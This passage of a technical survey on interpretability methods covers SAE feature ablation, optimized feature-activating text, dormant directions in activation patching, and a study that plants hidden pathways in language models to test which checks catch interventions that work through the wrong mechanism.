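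*From Input to Output* avoids the fixed list of tokens. Its software agent amplifies a feature in passages that already activate it and describes the tokens whose logits rise. Of 250 features from five layers of Gemma 2 2B, 215 ended up with adequate descriptions of both their triggers and their effects. A language model, with some review by the researchers, then classified how the two descriptions were related:

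| Relation | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Same meaning | 29.3% | Fires on construction materials and promotes "mortar" and "limestone" |
| Different but related meaning | 63.7% | Fires on tourism and promotes "Malibu" and "Kauai" |
| No clear connection | 7.0% | Fires on "progress" and promotes British forms such as "whilst" |

The output meaning therefore shifted from the input meaning, or had no clear connection to it, in 70.7% of the features. The exact shares are uncertain, because two SAE researchers who independently labeled 40 features agreed on the relation for only 70% of them. But a shift in meaning is clearly common on natural text. For example, the names of destinations are likely to follow a mention of tourism, so a model trained to predict the next word can learn to make them more likely. If optimized text about tourism makes "Malibu" more likely, that is therefore not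 evidence of an unnatural route.

### Removing features on natural text

Ablating a feature measures what it contributes at the activation a text produces, whereas amplifying it shows what it can do at a high setting. Liu and Deng used the weights of Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B to pick up to 100 features in each of 16 layers whose decoder rows promote a coherent group of tokens. They removed each feature on the passage that activates it most and measured the logit of the token it should promote most. For comparison, they removed another feature that was active at the same position and had a decoder row of about the same length, but promoted no coherent group.

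The median change in the logit was between 0.8 and 7.1 for the selected features, depending on the layer, and between 0.02 and 0.13 for the comparison features. The selected feature had the larger effect in 88% to 100% of pairs. Part of this gap may arise because Liu and Deng did not match the features' activations. Each selected feature was at its peak, while its comparison feature only had to be active, so the edits may have differed in size.

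Measuring only one token's logit can also miss a feature's main effect. Liu and Deng identified other features that should influence which tokens the next layer's attention heads attend to. Removing one of these features typically changed the predicted head's attention pattern at least 43 times as much as removing a comparison feature did. A researcher who measured only the logit of "refund" could wrongly conclude that such a feature does nothing.

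Munigety (2026), in *From Correlation to Cause*, found that the most selective features are often not the most consequential. The experiment used GPT-2 small on the task that Franco and colleagues studied, in which the model has to name the person who receives something. Some features in an SAE fire when a particular name is the answer and hardly fire when the same name is the giver. Munigety defined selectivity as the ratio of the two activations and measured how much ablation reduced the model's preference for the right name:

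| Feature for | Selectivity | Drop in logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| Sid | 321.5 | 0.34 |
| Eve | 165.2 | 0.30 |
| Jane | 18.8 | 1.16 |
| Mary | 8.8 | 0.97 |
| Dan | 5.3 | 0.41 |

Across all ten features Munigety tested, the correlation between selectivity and effect was −0.56. With so few features, a correlation that strong would arise by chance about 9% of the time, so the evidence for a negative relationship is weak. The selectivity ratio also becomes very large whenever its denominator is close to zero, even if the feature isn't especially active for the right name. Still, the table clearly shows that a very selective feature need not have a large effect.

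How often a feature fires also doesn't reliably predict whether it affects the output. *Causal Dimensionality of Transformer Representations* (2026) compared firing rates with estimated causal effects in 20 SAEs of four types. In three types, features that fired less often were more likely to be causal, with correlations between −0.10 and −0.70. In TopK SAEs, which keep a fixed number of the most active features, the correlation was +0.74.

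### Features that change while the model hardly does

All of these ablations used natural text. Li and colleagues used optimized text but did no ablation. Their one-token edits could switch chosen features on. In Gemma 2 9B, changing one token reduced the overlap between the most active features before and after the edit to roughly 20% to 30%. Edits that aimed to match the features of an unrelated text nearly doubled the overlap with that text's features. Attacks that aimed to switch off a single feature succeeded for about 90% of the chosen features.

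The model itself seemed to change much less. The miss rate of the probes for a text's subject or tone rose by at most 4.5 percentage points after the edits, and it didn't change in four of the twelve combinations of model and dataset. Li and colleagues also ended each text with "The previous sentence is about" and read the model's continuations, which rarely contained the inserted words.

A threshold in the SAE could explain some of the difference. If a small change in the activation vector *x* raises $e_i \cdot x$ for the refund feature from 0.95 to 1.05, it crosses the feature's threshold of 1 and the feature switches on. When many features are near their thresholds, a small change in *x* can greatly change the set of active features. Li and colleagues found that swapping one word for a synonym, chosen without optimization, lowered the overlap to between 66% and 73%.

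The evidence about outputs is weaker than the probe evidence because Li and colleagues read only a selection of continuations. They also did not remove the newly active features, so it is unclear whether those features affected the output.

### A matched ablation test

A researcher could answer that question by removing the same feature on natural and optimized text and comparing the effects. The following test is an illustration with invented numbers.

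The researcher chooses genuine complaints and optimized texts that all activate the refund feature at 6. EPO's less extreme prompts are useful here, because the highest-scoring ones may exceed anything in the corpus. In each text, the researcher removes the feature by subtracting $6d_i$ where it fires and records how the logits change. A real test would use the whole vocabulary, but three tokens are enough to show the calculation:

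| Text | "refund" | "receipt" | "sorry" | Size | Cosine with natural average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural complaints, average | −1.8 | −1.1 | −0.3 | 2.1 | 1.00 |
| Request for guineas | −1.8 | −0.8 | −0.5 | 2.0 | 0.99 |
| Oboe list | −0.2 | +0.1 | −0.2 | 0.3 | 0.48 |
| Stray brackets | +0.6 | −0.2 | +2.4 | 2.5 | −0.30 |

The size is the Euclidean length of the list of changes, so for the natural complaints it is $\sqrt{1.8^2 + 1.1^2 + 0.3^2}$, or 2.1. The cosine measures whether the same tokens rise and fall in similar proportions. Suppose individual complaints have sizes between 1.7 and 2.5 and cosines above 0.9 with their average. The request for guineas falls within both ranges, so removing the feature has its usual effect there. Removing it has little effect on the oboe list. On the stray brackets, the effect is as large as on a complaint but points in a different direction,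 so comparing only sizes would miss the difference.

A second feature might also fire on complaints, but removing it there changes the logits by only 0.1. If removing it on an optimized text also changes them by 0.1, the match is not evidence that the optimized text acts on the model as natural text does, because removing almost any minor feature might have the same effect. Comparison features like Liu and Deng's would show how large an effect must be to count as evidence. A change of 2.5 on the optimized text would be informative, because it would mean the text had given the feature an influence it lacks on complaints.

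The researcher also has to decide how to insert the SAE. In *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) replace the activation with the SAE's reconstruction in both runs and remove the feature in only one, so that the reconstruction error isn't mistaken for the feature's effect. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) instead calculates the error on the original input and adds it back unchanged, so that the model behaves normally until a feature is removed. The second method is safer for optimized text because an SAE may reconstruct strange strings badly, and using only its reconstruction could discard the part of the activation that makes the string unusual.

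Matching the activations makes the edit identical in every text, so any difference in the effect comes from the rest of the internal state. However, the edit may subtract something that isn't there. If the decoder row has length 1 and no component along the unusual direction that the stray brackets use, *x* may contain nothing along $d_i$. Subtracting $6d_i$ then changes the component of *x* along the decoder row from 0 to −6, so the output changes because the edit added a negative component rather than because it removed a real contribution. Measuring $x \cdot d_i$ before the ablation would reveal this. The risk depends on how closely the encoder column and decoder row align. Liu and Deng found an average cosine of about 0.8 between them in Gemma 2 9B, falling to about 0.55 in early layers, and much lower values in Llama 3.1 8B.

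### Context, saturation and compensation

A feature's effect on the output may differ between natural and optimized text, but this isn't enough to show that the optimized text works unnaturally, because the effect also varies among natural texts. Hoang and colleagues removed the same features from Gemma 2 2B in many contexts and found that the resulting changes in the logits rarely followed one consistent direction. Features tied to facts, such as a city's country, more often had effects confined to a few directions, while features tied to operations such as copying mostly had scattered effects. Scattered effects make sense for a copying feature, which should promote "enlarged" in one text and "berry" in another, depending on which word the model has to copy. For such a feature, a low cosine between the effects in natural and optimized text is weak evidence that the optimized text works unnaturally.

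Rewording a sentence can substantially change the effect of ablation. When Munigety rephrased the sentences about names, the features' activations fell by only 10% to 20%, but the average effect of ablation fell from 0.89 to 0.42, and for Sid it fell from 0.85 to 0.08. A researcher who saw such a drop on optimized text might attribute it to the optimization, although ordinary rewording can produce it. The natural set should therefore include varied wording, and some of its texts should resemble the optimized ones in length and ending. Adding the same short ending to every text, as Li and colleagues did, would also make the predicted words easier to compare.

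*Saturation* means a quantity has little room left to change. Lowering a token's logit by 1 reduces its probability from 50% to 27%, but only from 99% to 97.3%. Comparing logits avoids this problem, but later layers can saturate too. If an optimized text repeats its request for a refund five times, other features may keep the model predicting "refund" after the refund feature is removed. Later layers also rescale the activation vector before using it. If an optimized text produces a vector twice as long, the same edit changes the rescaled vector about half as much.

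Guo and colleagues point out that the effect of a full edit depends on how the gradient changes between the original and edited activations. A researcher can examine this by removing the feature in steps. Suppose removing a quarter of the activation lowers the logit of "refund" by 0.1, while removing all of it lowers the logit by 2. The logit barely changes at first, so a small effect on another text may only mean that the edit didn't get past this initial range.

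Later layers can also compensate for the missing feature. Munigety removed the 15 most selective name features together, and GPT-2 still chose the right name in 98% of the test sentences. Munigety attributes this to redundant pathways, which is plausible, but removing 15 features is a weaker test than it seems. The ten most selective features belong to ten different names, so most of the removed features probably had little to do with the answer in any one sentence. To detect compensation, a researcher can measure the units just after the edit as well as the final output. If the next layer changes in the same way on both texts but only one output changes, the difference arises in later layers. Clamping later units to their natural ranges would then help test whether the difference depends on an unusual internal state.

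### Retesting the meaning on new natural text

The matched test measures what happens after the feature activates. In the converse check, the researcher writes new, ordinary sentences with the meaning that the optimized text suggests and tests whether they activate the feature.

If a text that fits a feature's proposed meaning fails to activate the feature, the meaning may be wrong, or the feature may miss many texts it should detect. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, measured how often features miss such texts. They gave GPT-4.1 mini 15 passages that activate a feature and had it write ten similar ones. The feature's sensitivity is the share of new passages that activate it. They deliberately gave the model no description of the feature. In early trials, adding an automatically generated description had made the new texts less likely to activate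 the feature, apparently because the descriptions were often too broad.

In an SAE with about a million features for Gemma 2 2B, most features in the sample had high sensitivity. But of 1,347 features that seemed clearly interpretable, 82 fired on at most half of the new passages and 23 on at most a fifth. The quality of the new passages probably doesn't explain these failures, because human judges called 79% of the passages that failed to activate their feature indistinguishable from the original examples, compared with 83% of genuine activating passages. Average sensitivity was also lower in larger SAEs, falling from 0.92–0.94 with 65,000 features to 0.85–0.87 with a million.

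These rates provide a baseline for the converse check. Suppose the refund feature fires on nine of ten passages written from its corpus examples but on only two of ten written from the meaning that the optimized text suggested (invented numbers). The proposed meaning is then probably wrong or too broad, because the feature fires reliably on passages modeled on its corpus examples. If it fires on only two of ten in both cases, we can't tell whether the proposed meaning is at fault or the feature is just insensitive.

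The baseline is hardest to get for the features that most need optimized text. Tian and colleagues excluded features with fewer than 15 examples in 2 million tokens and features that often stopped firing when they shortened the passages. These two rules removed 79% of the features they sampled from the largest SAEs. They also counted any activation above zero. Researchers should record activation strength too, because if an optimized text reached 6, new sentences that reach only 0.3 would not explain most of its activation.

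The check should also include near misses, which are sentences that ought not to activate the feature. The agent in *From Input to Output* has a language model write both triggers and near misses from its description of a feature. After the agent revised its descriptions, 94% of the intended triggers activated their features and 93% of the near misses did not. Testing words only in isolation can lead a researcher to reject a real trigger. One feature stayed inactive on all of about 256,000 tokens presented alone, but 39 of them, including "flawless" and "manageable", activated it when they followed the word "Despite".

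New sentences that activate the feature can also serve as the natural texts in the ablation test. This is especially helpful when the corpus has no examples of the trigger, as with the request for guineas. The researcher can write other old-fashioned requests, keep those that activate the feature at about 6, and ablate the feature in each. If the logits change as they do on modern complaints, the feature represents a request for a refund in old wording as well as modern, and the optimized text has revealed this wider meaning.

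## Dormant directions: effects that natural inputs never produce

Ablation and patching edit a model's internal state directly, which can create a state that no ordinary text produces. If that state changes the output, a researcher may credit a feature with an effect it never has on natural text. In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda explain how this happens, using a network small enough to check by hand.

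### A three-number example

The network takes a number *x* and computes the hidden state (*x*, 0, *x*). Its output is twice the second entry plus the third, which equals *x*, so *x* reaches the output only through the third entry. The first entry also carries *x*, but the output doesn't depend on it, so it is a disconnected direction. The second entry is a dormant direction because it is zero for every input but would change the output if it took another value.

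Suppose a researcher wants to know whether the direction *v* = (1, 1, 0)/√2 represents *x*. Patching along a direction replaces only the part of the state that lies along it. The input −1 gives the state (−1, 0, −1), which measures −1/√2 along *v*. The input 1 gives (1, 0, 1), which measures 1/√2. The difference is √2, so patching from the input 1 into the run on −1 gives

$$(-1, 0, -1) + \sqrt{2}\cdot\frac{(1, 1, 0)}{\sqrt{2}} = (0, 1, -1).$$

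The output is now 2 × 1 − 1 = 1 instead of −1 because the patch activated the dormant entry. The third entry, which normally carries *x* to the output, is still −1. The patch makes *v* appear to represent *x* because it has the same effect on the output as changing the input.

Patching either entry alone would not change the output, because the output ignores the disconnected entry and the dormant entry is zero in both runs. Patching along an equal mixture of the two does change it, because the patch takes the difference between the runs in the disconnected entry and writes half of it into the dormant one. If the direction lies at an angle θ from the disconnected entry toward the dormant one, the patch writes cos θ sin θ times the difference into the dormant entry. This is largest at 45 degrees, so training a direction to have a large effect pushes it toward an equal mixture.

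Makelov and colleagues define disconnected and dormant directions for any part of a network. A direction is disconnected if changing the state along it never changes the output. It is dormant if replacing its value with the value from another input in the dataset almost never changes the output much, but some other value would. Whether a direction is dormant therefore depends on the dataset, and optimized text may lie outside that dataset.

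### The same effect in GPT-2

Their main case is the task that Munigety also used, in which GPT-2 Small must name the person who receives something. The sentence names two people, and the model relies partly on which one comes first. Attention heads in layers 7 and 8 write this signal to the residual stream, and heads in layers 9 to 11 read it. The multilayer perceptron (MLP) in layer 8 sits between them, but earlier work found that it contributes little.

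The researchers trained a direction in this MLP's hidden units with distributed alignment search (DAS), which adjusts a direction until patching along it changes the output as intended. They then patched between sentences that differed only in the order of the names. On new names and sentence templates, patching along the direction reduced the logit difference between the right and the wrong name by 46.7%, while patching the whole MLP layer increased it by 8%.

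The disconnected part of a direction in an MLP can be calculated exactly. This MLP has 3,072 hidden units but writes only 768 numbers to the residual stream, so at least 2,304 dimensions of its hidden state can't affect anything later. Removing the disconnected part of the trained direction cut the effect from 46.7% to 13.5%. The remaining part was slightly longer than the part removed, close to the equal mixture the example predicts. After the patch, the MLP wrote a strong signal about the names' order along the direction that the later heads read, where it had written almost nothing about that order before.

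A direction in an MLP with random weights had an even larger effect. This suggests that the effect depends on the layer's position rather than its learned weights. Makelov and colleagues therefore expect such directions in most MLPs that lie between two components communicating through the residual stream.

DAS can also find directions that the model does use. Patching along one such direction in the residual stream after layer 8 reduced the logit difference by 140.7%, so the model typically preferred the wrong name. The reduction was still 127.5% after removing the part of the direction that the relevant later heads don't read. The paper recommends searching in the residual stream, because everything the model adds at a position passes through it.

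### The same direction as a target for text

The following illustration, with invented numbers, carries the example over to optimized text. Suppose that a layer of a language model contains the same three entries, and that the earlier layers can change them separately. A researcher treats the activation along *v* as a feature and searches for text that maximizes it:

| Text | State | Activation along *v* | Output |
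|---|---|---|---|
| Natural passage | (1, 0, 1) | 0.7 | 1 |
| String that raises the disconnected entry | (5, 0, 1) | 3.5 | 1 |
| String that raises the dormant entry | (1, 4, 1) | 3.5 | 9 |

The search scores both strings equally, even though one produces the same output as the natural passage and the other produces an output that natural text never does. A fluency penalty would help tell them apart only if they happened to differ in fluency.

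Ablation fails here too, because it makes the feature seem equally important for both strings. Removing the activation along *v* changes the states to (2.5, −2.5, 1) and (−1.5, 1.5, 1), and both outputs drop by 5, from 1 to −4 and from 9 to 4. In the string that raised only the disconnected entry, the ablation itself created the effect by pushing the dormant entry down to −2.5.

Resetting only the dormant entry to its natural value of 0 distinguishes the two strings. One string's output stays at 1, and the other's falls from 9 to 1. For a real direction in an MLP's hidden units, a researcher can use the layer's weights to separate out the disconnected part, then measure which part the optimized text has raised. Makelov and colleagues found no direction in the residual stream after layer 8 that all later components ignore, so directions there can't be split as cleanly.

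### What text can reach

A patch can set a state to any value, whereas text can only produce states that the model's earlier layers compute from it. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, call the set of states that some input can produce the "data-induced submanifold". In the three-number network, these states form the line (*x*, 0, *x*). The dormant entry is 0 everywhere on that line, so no input to the network could switch it on or produce the patched state (0, 1, −1).

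A language model accepts far more inputs, but it has limits of the same kind. The hidden units in GPT-2's MLPs use an activation function whose output never falls below about −0.17, so no text can bring a unit's output to −5, although a patch can. To raise the activation along a dormant direction, text must activate neurons or attention heads that write to it, and these usually write to other directions as well. The generator that De Schamphelaere and colleagues trained could hardly align Qwen's activations with random directions, which suggests that these limits matter in practice.

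However, natural text produces only a small part of the states that some string could produce. A direction may be dormant across an entire corpus and still respond to a string that nobody would write. If a search finds such a string, anyone who enters it will get the same output, so the effect is real in a way that a patch's effect may not be. The effect is still weak evidence of what the feature does in ordinary writing.

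### Whether these cases are illusions

Wu and colleagues reject the word "illusion". They regard these effects as facts about how networks represent information, and they argue that the test for illusions also rejects directions that a network really uses.

Their counterexample is the working direction in the three-number network, (0, 0, 1). The part of it that affects the output is (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching with this part alone keeps only 20% of the effect, so the working direction looks illusory.

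That figure depends on leaving the part at its reduced length, whereas Makelov and colleagues rescale it to length 1 before patching. With rescaling, a patch along (0, 2, 1)/√5 keeps its full effect, although Wu and colleagues say that rescaling would make the result even worse. But the illusory direction also keeps its full effect, because the output reads only one direction and the readable part of any other direction points along it. Without rescaling, the illusory direction keeps 40%, twice as much as the working one. Wu and colleagues are therefore right that the test doesn't separate the two directions in this network, though not for the reason they give. In GPT-2, where the MLP outputs 768 numbers instead of one, removing the disconnected part affected the MLP direction far more than the residual stream direction.

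There is also a more basic disagreement about how to describe the network, which the mathematics does not settle. The network's output can be written as *x* − *x* + *x*, where the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 contributes the first *x*, the direction (1, −1, 0)/√2 contributes −*x*, and the third entry contributes the last *x*. In this description, the network has two copies of *x* that normally cancel, and the patch changes only one of them.

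Makelov and colleagues discussed this possibility in their original paper and considered it unlikely for GPT-2, because strong signals that cancel almost exactly are probably rare and because the effect appears even with random weights. It would also be surprising if every MLP between two communicating components took part in the computation.

Wu and colleagues agree that such directions will be common, since natural activations can vary along directions that later layers ignore. They are less convinced by the evidence from real models. The MLP direction changed GPT-2's preferred name in only 4.2% of cases, which they interpret as a failure to find any relevant structure. They also object to measuring the reduction in logit difference, because a fall in probability from 0.505 to 0.5025 counts as a reduction of about 50%.

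This is true of the formula but doesn't describe GPT-2 well, since GPT-2 favors the right name by about 33 to 1 on average. Cutting the logit difference by 46.7% lowers those odds to about 6 to 1. Makelov and colleagues also point out that several components normally share this signal, so one can matter without changing the prediction by itself.

The objection to their second case is stronger. They trained a separate direction for each pair of facts in GPT-2 XL, for instance to make the model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. A direction fitted to one pair may do no more than produce that one answer.

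Makelov and colleagues do not seem to have published a separate rebuttal. The 2024 conference version of *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* keeps the word "illusion" but says that the effect seems strongest when a method overfits to a small dataset. Atticus Geiger, who co-wrote the reply, had by then joined as a co-author.

### Harmless and pernicious divergence

Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) treat the problem more generally in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*. They call a state divergent if an intervention has moved it outside the range of natural states. They found divergence with three common methods: adding the average difference between two classes, patching along directions trained with DAS, and replacing activations with their SAE reconstructions.

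Even copying a single value from one natural state into another can produce a state that no natural input produces. Suppose the natural states fill a disk of radius 1 around the origin. The points (1, 0) and (0, 1) both lie on its edge. A patch that takes the first coordinate from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the disk.

Divergence is harmless when later computation doesn't use it, as with the disconnected entry. It is pernicious when it activates a hidden pathway, which is a unit, direction or subcircuit that is inactive on natural inputs. Grant and colleagues stress that the same divergence can be harmless to one claim and harmful to another. For example, a change that later layers cancel out doesn't affect a claim about the output, but it can mislead a researcher studying one of the layers in between.

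They illustrate a hidden pathway with a classifier that has three hidden units, each of which outputs zero when its input is negative. The classifier assigns a state to class A if the sum of the units is positive. One of the units receives

$$h_1 + h_2 - h_3 - h_4.$$

The natural states of class A are (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0), which both give this unit an input of 0. The natural states of class B are (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1), which give it inputs of −1 and −2. The unit therefore never fires on a natural state. The other two units detect class A.

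A researcher now adds the average difference between the classes, (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5), to the class B state (0, 0, 1, 0). The result is (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5). The silent unit receives 0.5 and fires, while the two units that normally detect class A stay at zero. The classifier outputs A with a total of 0.5, the same total as one of the natural class A states, so the researcher can't tell from the answer or the score that the network used a different pathway.

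A hidden pathway can also have no visible effect until the context changes. Grant and colleagues extend the example with a third class, C, and a number supplied by the context. The patched state still leads to A when that number is 0.7 but leads to C when it is 0.8, although no natural state would lead to C at that value. Ruling out such effects would require testing the intervention in every possible context.

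The proposed remedy changes how a researcher trains the direction to patch. Besides rewarding the intended output, the training penalizes the distance between the patched state and the average of natural states that already have the properties the patch is supposed to produce. In a language model with 7 billion parameters, a small penalty reduced divergence without lowering the patch's accuracy. On artificial data, a version of the penalty that applies only to the directions that matter reduced divergence from 0.032 to 0.007, and the trained directions transferred better to classes outside the training set.

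Grant and colleagues caution that less divergence doesn't guarantee the absence of hidden pathways. One reason is that an average of natural states can be a poor model of a natural state. In their example, the average of the two class A states is (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), and all three units output zero for it, so the classifier wouldn't assign it to class A.

The remedy constrains an edit, so it doesn't apply directly to optimized text, which involves no edit. The closest equivalent would be a search that penalizes text when it produces internal states far from those produced by natural passages that activate the same feature. *Feature Accentuation* does something similar for images. A fluency penalty doesn't constrain internal states, because it depends only on the tokens. A penalty on internal states would be hard to set up for features with few good corpus examples, and it could exclude a real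 trigger that the corpus lacks.

Grant and colleagues also suggest checking which units an intervention switches on, a check that is easy to adapt to text. A researcher could list the units that fire on the optimized text but on none of the natural passages that activate the feature, then set those units to zero and see whether the output returns to normal. An unusual string will probably switch on many harmless units as well, and only experiments can show how often the check catches a hidden pathway.

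### When part of a state has more effect than the whole

GPT-2's MLP direction had a large effect, although patching the entire layer had almost none. *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) investigated how common this is by comparing directions trained with DAS to whole-state patching, which copies the entire state at the same place from one run to another. Whole-state patching involves no training, so it can't select a direction for having a large effect.

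The comparison covered 18,221 combinations of task, layer and part of the sentence in six models with up to about a billion parameters. Patching the trained direction had a significantly larger effect than patching the whole state at 16,489 of them. At 4,300, patching the whole state had no significant positive effect, but patching the direction still changed the output. The direction's median effect at those 4,300 was 4% of the effect of replacing the entire input, though one in ten exceeded 43%.

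Patching part of a change in the state can have more effect than patching the whole change, because the other parts may have the opposite effect. For small changes, the effects of perpendicular parts add up to the effect of the whole. Tanyel and Ayvaz give an example in which the input changes the state by (1, 0), while the output depends equally on both coordinates. Copying the whole state changes the output by 1. Patching along a direction 22.5 degrees from the first coordinate changes it by 1.207, and patching along the perpendicular direction changes it by −0.207. If the output depended only on the second coordinate, copying the whole state would have no effect, but patching along a direction halfway between the two coordinates, again a mixture of a disconnected direction and a dormant one, would still change the output by 0.5.

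The size of the excess depends largely on the training objective. DAS usually trains a direction to make the intended answer more likely, which favors directions with large effects. When Tanyel and Ayvaz instead trained directions to match the effect of the whole state, the directions' effects stayed close to it. SAE features are not trained this way, so these rates don't apply to them.

Much of the excess effect comes from attention. In one movie review, copying the whole state at the word "cherished" in layer 10 of Qwen2.5-0.5B produced 9% of the effect of replacing the entire input, while patching only the trained direction produced 86%. The direction worked mainly by making later positions attend more to that word, and holding the attention pattern fixed removed 89% of its effect. A patch along one direction never changes the state by more than whole-state patching does, so the edit doesn't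 have to be unusually large to have this effect.

Tanyel and Ayvaz recommend reporting the effect of whole-state patching next to that of any trained direction, both alone and together with one other part of the sentence. If the direction has the larger effect, a researcher shouldn't count the excess as further evidence about what the model does at the patched location. If only the direction has an effect, the result isn't evidence that the model uses that location.

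This check compares effect sizes, so it can't identify a mechanism. It would flag the MLP direction in GPT-2 but miss the original three-number case, where the illusory direction has exactly the same effect as the whole state. It would also flag the residual stream direction that Makelov and colleagues validated, because that direction's effect was 140.7%, compared with 123.6% for the whole residual stream. Whole-state patching is also an imperfect standard, because it can combine states from two runs in a way that no single text does. In Pythia-410m, copying the states at two words of a sentence had about 120% of the effect of replacing the whole sentence.

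Whole-state patching shows what the model does on natural text only if the copied state comes from natural text, so it can mislead when the state comes from optimized text. In the illustration, the natural passage has an output of 1, and patching along *v* from either string raises it by 4. Copying the whole state from the string that raised the disconnected entry has no effect, so the check finds an excess. Copying it from the string that raised the dormant entry raises the output by 8, so the check finds no excess, even though this is the string with the abnormal output. The check correctly shows that patching along *v* misrepresents the harmless string, but it can't show that the other string acts through an entry that natural text never uses.

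Tanyel and Ayvaz leave open whether inputs can activate the routes that their trained directions activate, or whether only edits can. A researcher could test this directly by optimizing text to raise activation along those directions at the 4,300 places where whole-state patching had no significant effect. The researcher could then check whether the text changes the output and whether holding attention fixed removes the change.

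## Planted pathways: a test of which checks detect the wrong mechanism

Checks like the one Tanyel and Ayvaz recommend are hard to evaluate on an ordinary model, because nobody knows which interventions work through a route that natural text never uses. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) avoided this problem by adding hidden pathways to four language models, ranging from GPT-2 small (124 million parameters) to Qwen2.5-7B (7 billion). They could repeat a successful intervention with these pathways switched off to see whether its success depended on them.

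They ran about 1.4 million interventions, all of which edited activations directly rather than using optimized text. The results are still relevant to optimized text because some of the edits came from a search that, like EPO, maximizes a score regardless of how the model reaches it.

### Building a pathway that benchmark prompts never use

In the agreement task, the model continues phrases such as "The keys near the cabinet" with "are" or "is", and in the gender task, phrases such as "The king from Paris said that" with "he" or "she". The prompts come in pairs that differ only in number or gender. An intervention changes the residual stream at one token in one layer, and it succeeds if the model then gives the answer that fits the other prompt in the pair. The margin, LD, is the difference between the logits of the two answers.

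Each planted unit reads a direction *u* at the last token in a later layer. If $\tilde{x}$ is the input to that layer's MLP on prompt *x*, the unit computes

$$a(x) = \max(0,\; u \cdot \tilde{x} - b), \qquad b = \max_{x \in D}\,(u \cdot \tilde{x}) + \delta,$$

where *D* contains all the benchmark prompts and δ is a small safety margin. Suppose the measurement along *u* never exceeds 4 on any benchmark prompt and δ is 0.5 (invented numbers). The threshold *b* is then 4.5, so the unit outputs zero on every prompt and the model answers as it did before. An edit that raises the measurement to 5.5 switches the unit on. Exceeding the threshold by one standard deviation of the natural values typically moves LD by about 3.

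Each modified model has 24 such units. Half of them read directions along which natural activations vary a lot, so an edit can reach them by exaggerating an ordinary change. The other half read directions with very little natural variation, much like the dormant directions in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*. The four families of pathways differ in where the units send their output:

| Family | Destination of the output | What becomes unusual |
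|---|---|---|
| Silent | Straight to the residual stream | New units that are otherwise always off |
| Hijack | One existing neuron | That neuron's value |
| Distributed | 64 existing neurons | Those neurons' values |
| In-range | 128 existing neurons, each kept within its natural range | Only the combination of values |

Liu and Chen compared the margin after each intervention with the pathways on and off. They call an intervention *pathway-dominated* if the pathways supply more than half of the margin, and a *wrong-mechanism success* if it produces the intended answer only while the pathways are on. Suppose the intended answer leads by 4 with the pathways on. If it still leads by 1 with them off, the intervention is pathway-dominated but would have succeeded without them. If it trails by 1, the intervention is a wrong-mechanism success.

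### Searching for a direction

Some of the interventions copy the whole activation from the other prompt, and some add a multiple of the average difference between the two classes. The rest patch along directions found by distributed alignment search (DAS), which *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) introduced. For a direction *a* of length 1, the edited activation is

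$$\hat{h} = h_t + \big[(h_s - h_t) \cdot a\big]\, a,$$

where $h_t$ is the activation on the target prompt, which the researcher edits, and $h_s$ is the activation on the other prompt. Gradient descent adjusts *a* to make the other prompt's answer as likely as possible, while the model's weights stay fixed.

Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of edits that produce the intended answer. *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* (2026) takes high accuracy to mean that the model faithfully implements the hypothesis being tested. But DAS optimizes only for the intended answer, just as a search for feature-activating text optimizes only for activation. If a hidden pathway produces the answer more easily than the model's own mechanism does, DAS may find that pathway instead.

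### Why distance from natural activations fails

An obvious way to catch a bad edit is to measure how far the edited activation lies from natural ones. The simplest measure is the distance to the nearest natural activation. Grant and colleagues used the local-PCA distance, which takes the 30 nearest natural activations, finds the main directions in which they vary, and measures how far the edited activation lies from the flat surface spanned by those directions.

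Liu and Chen graded each check by its AUROC, the probability that it scores a random wrong-mechanism success above a random genuine one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. These are the lowest and highest averages for any combination of model, task and pathway family:

| Check | Silent, hijack and distributed | In-range |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest-neighbor distance | 0.21–0.62 | 0.20–0.54 |
| Local-PCA distance | 0.21–0.62 | 0.20–0.54 |
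| Mahalanobis distance | 0.28–0.82 | 0.30–0.68 |
| Transplant test | 0.57–0.87 | 0.23–0.59 |
| Distance in later layers | 0.57–0.94 | 0.35–0.91 |
| Clamping later neurons to their ranges | 0.82–1.00 | 0.39–0.94 |
| Clamping after local projection | 0.82–0.99 | 0.48–0.90 |

The first two checks never scored above 0.62. On the gender task they scored below chance for every model, which means that wrong-mechanism successes tended to lie closer to natural activations than genuine successes did.

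Liu and Chen offer a plausible explanation. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an edit of size 3 is needed to change the answer through the model's own mechanism, but a planted pathway adds enough to the margin for an edit of size 1 to succeed. The small edits then succeed only because of the pathway, while the large ones would have succeeded without it. A researcher who looks only at successful edits and trusts the smallest would choose the ones that depend on the planted pathway.

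When Liu and Chen included failed interventions, the same distances were better at detecting pathway-dominated interventions, scoring 0.53 to 0.84. This is probably because many failed interventions were too small to switch on a pathway. But the lower scores, from successful interventions alone, matter more because researchers usually draw conclusions from those.

Distance also can't distinguish a harmful change from one that later layers ignore. In a small artificial classifier, when Liu and Chen set the threshold for each distance measure low enough to catch 90% of the harmful edits, the measure also flagged at least 93% of the harmless ones.

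The other two checks in the table that examine the edited activation were inconsistent. Mahalanobis distance gives more weight to deviations in directions where natural activations vary little. The transplant test, also from Grant and colleagues, takes the unnatural part of the edited activation, adds it to activations on natural prompts, and records the largest change in the margin. It did fairly well on some tasks but fell below chance on six of the eight combinations of model and task with in-range pathways.

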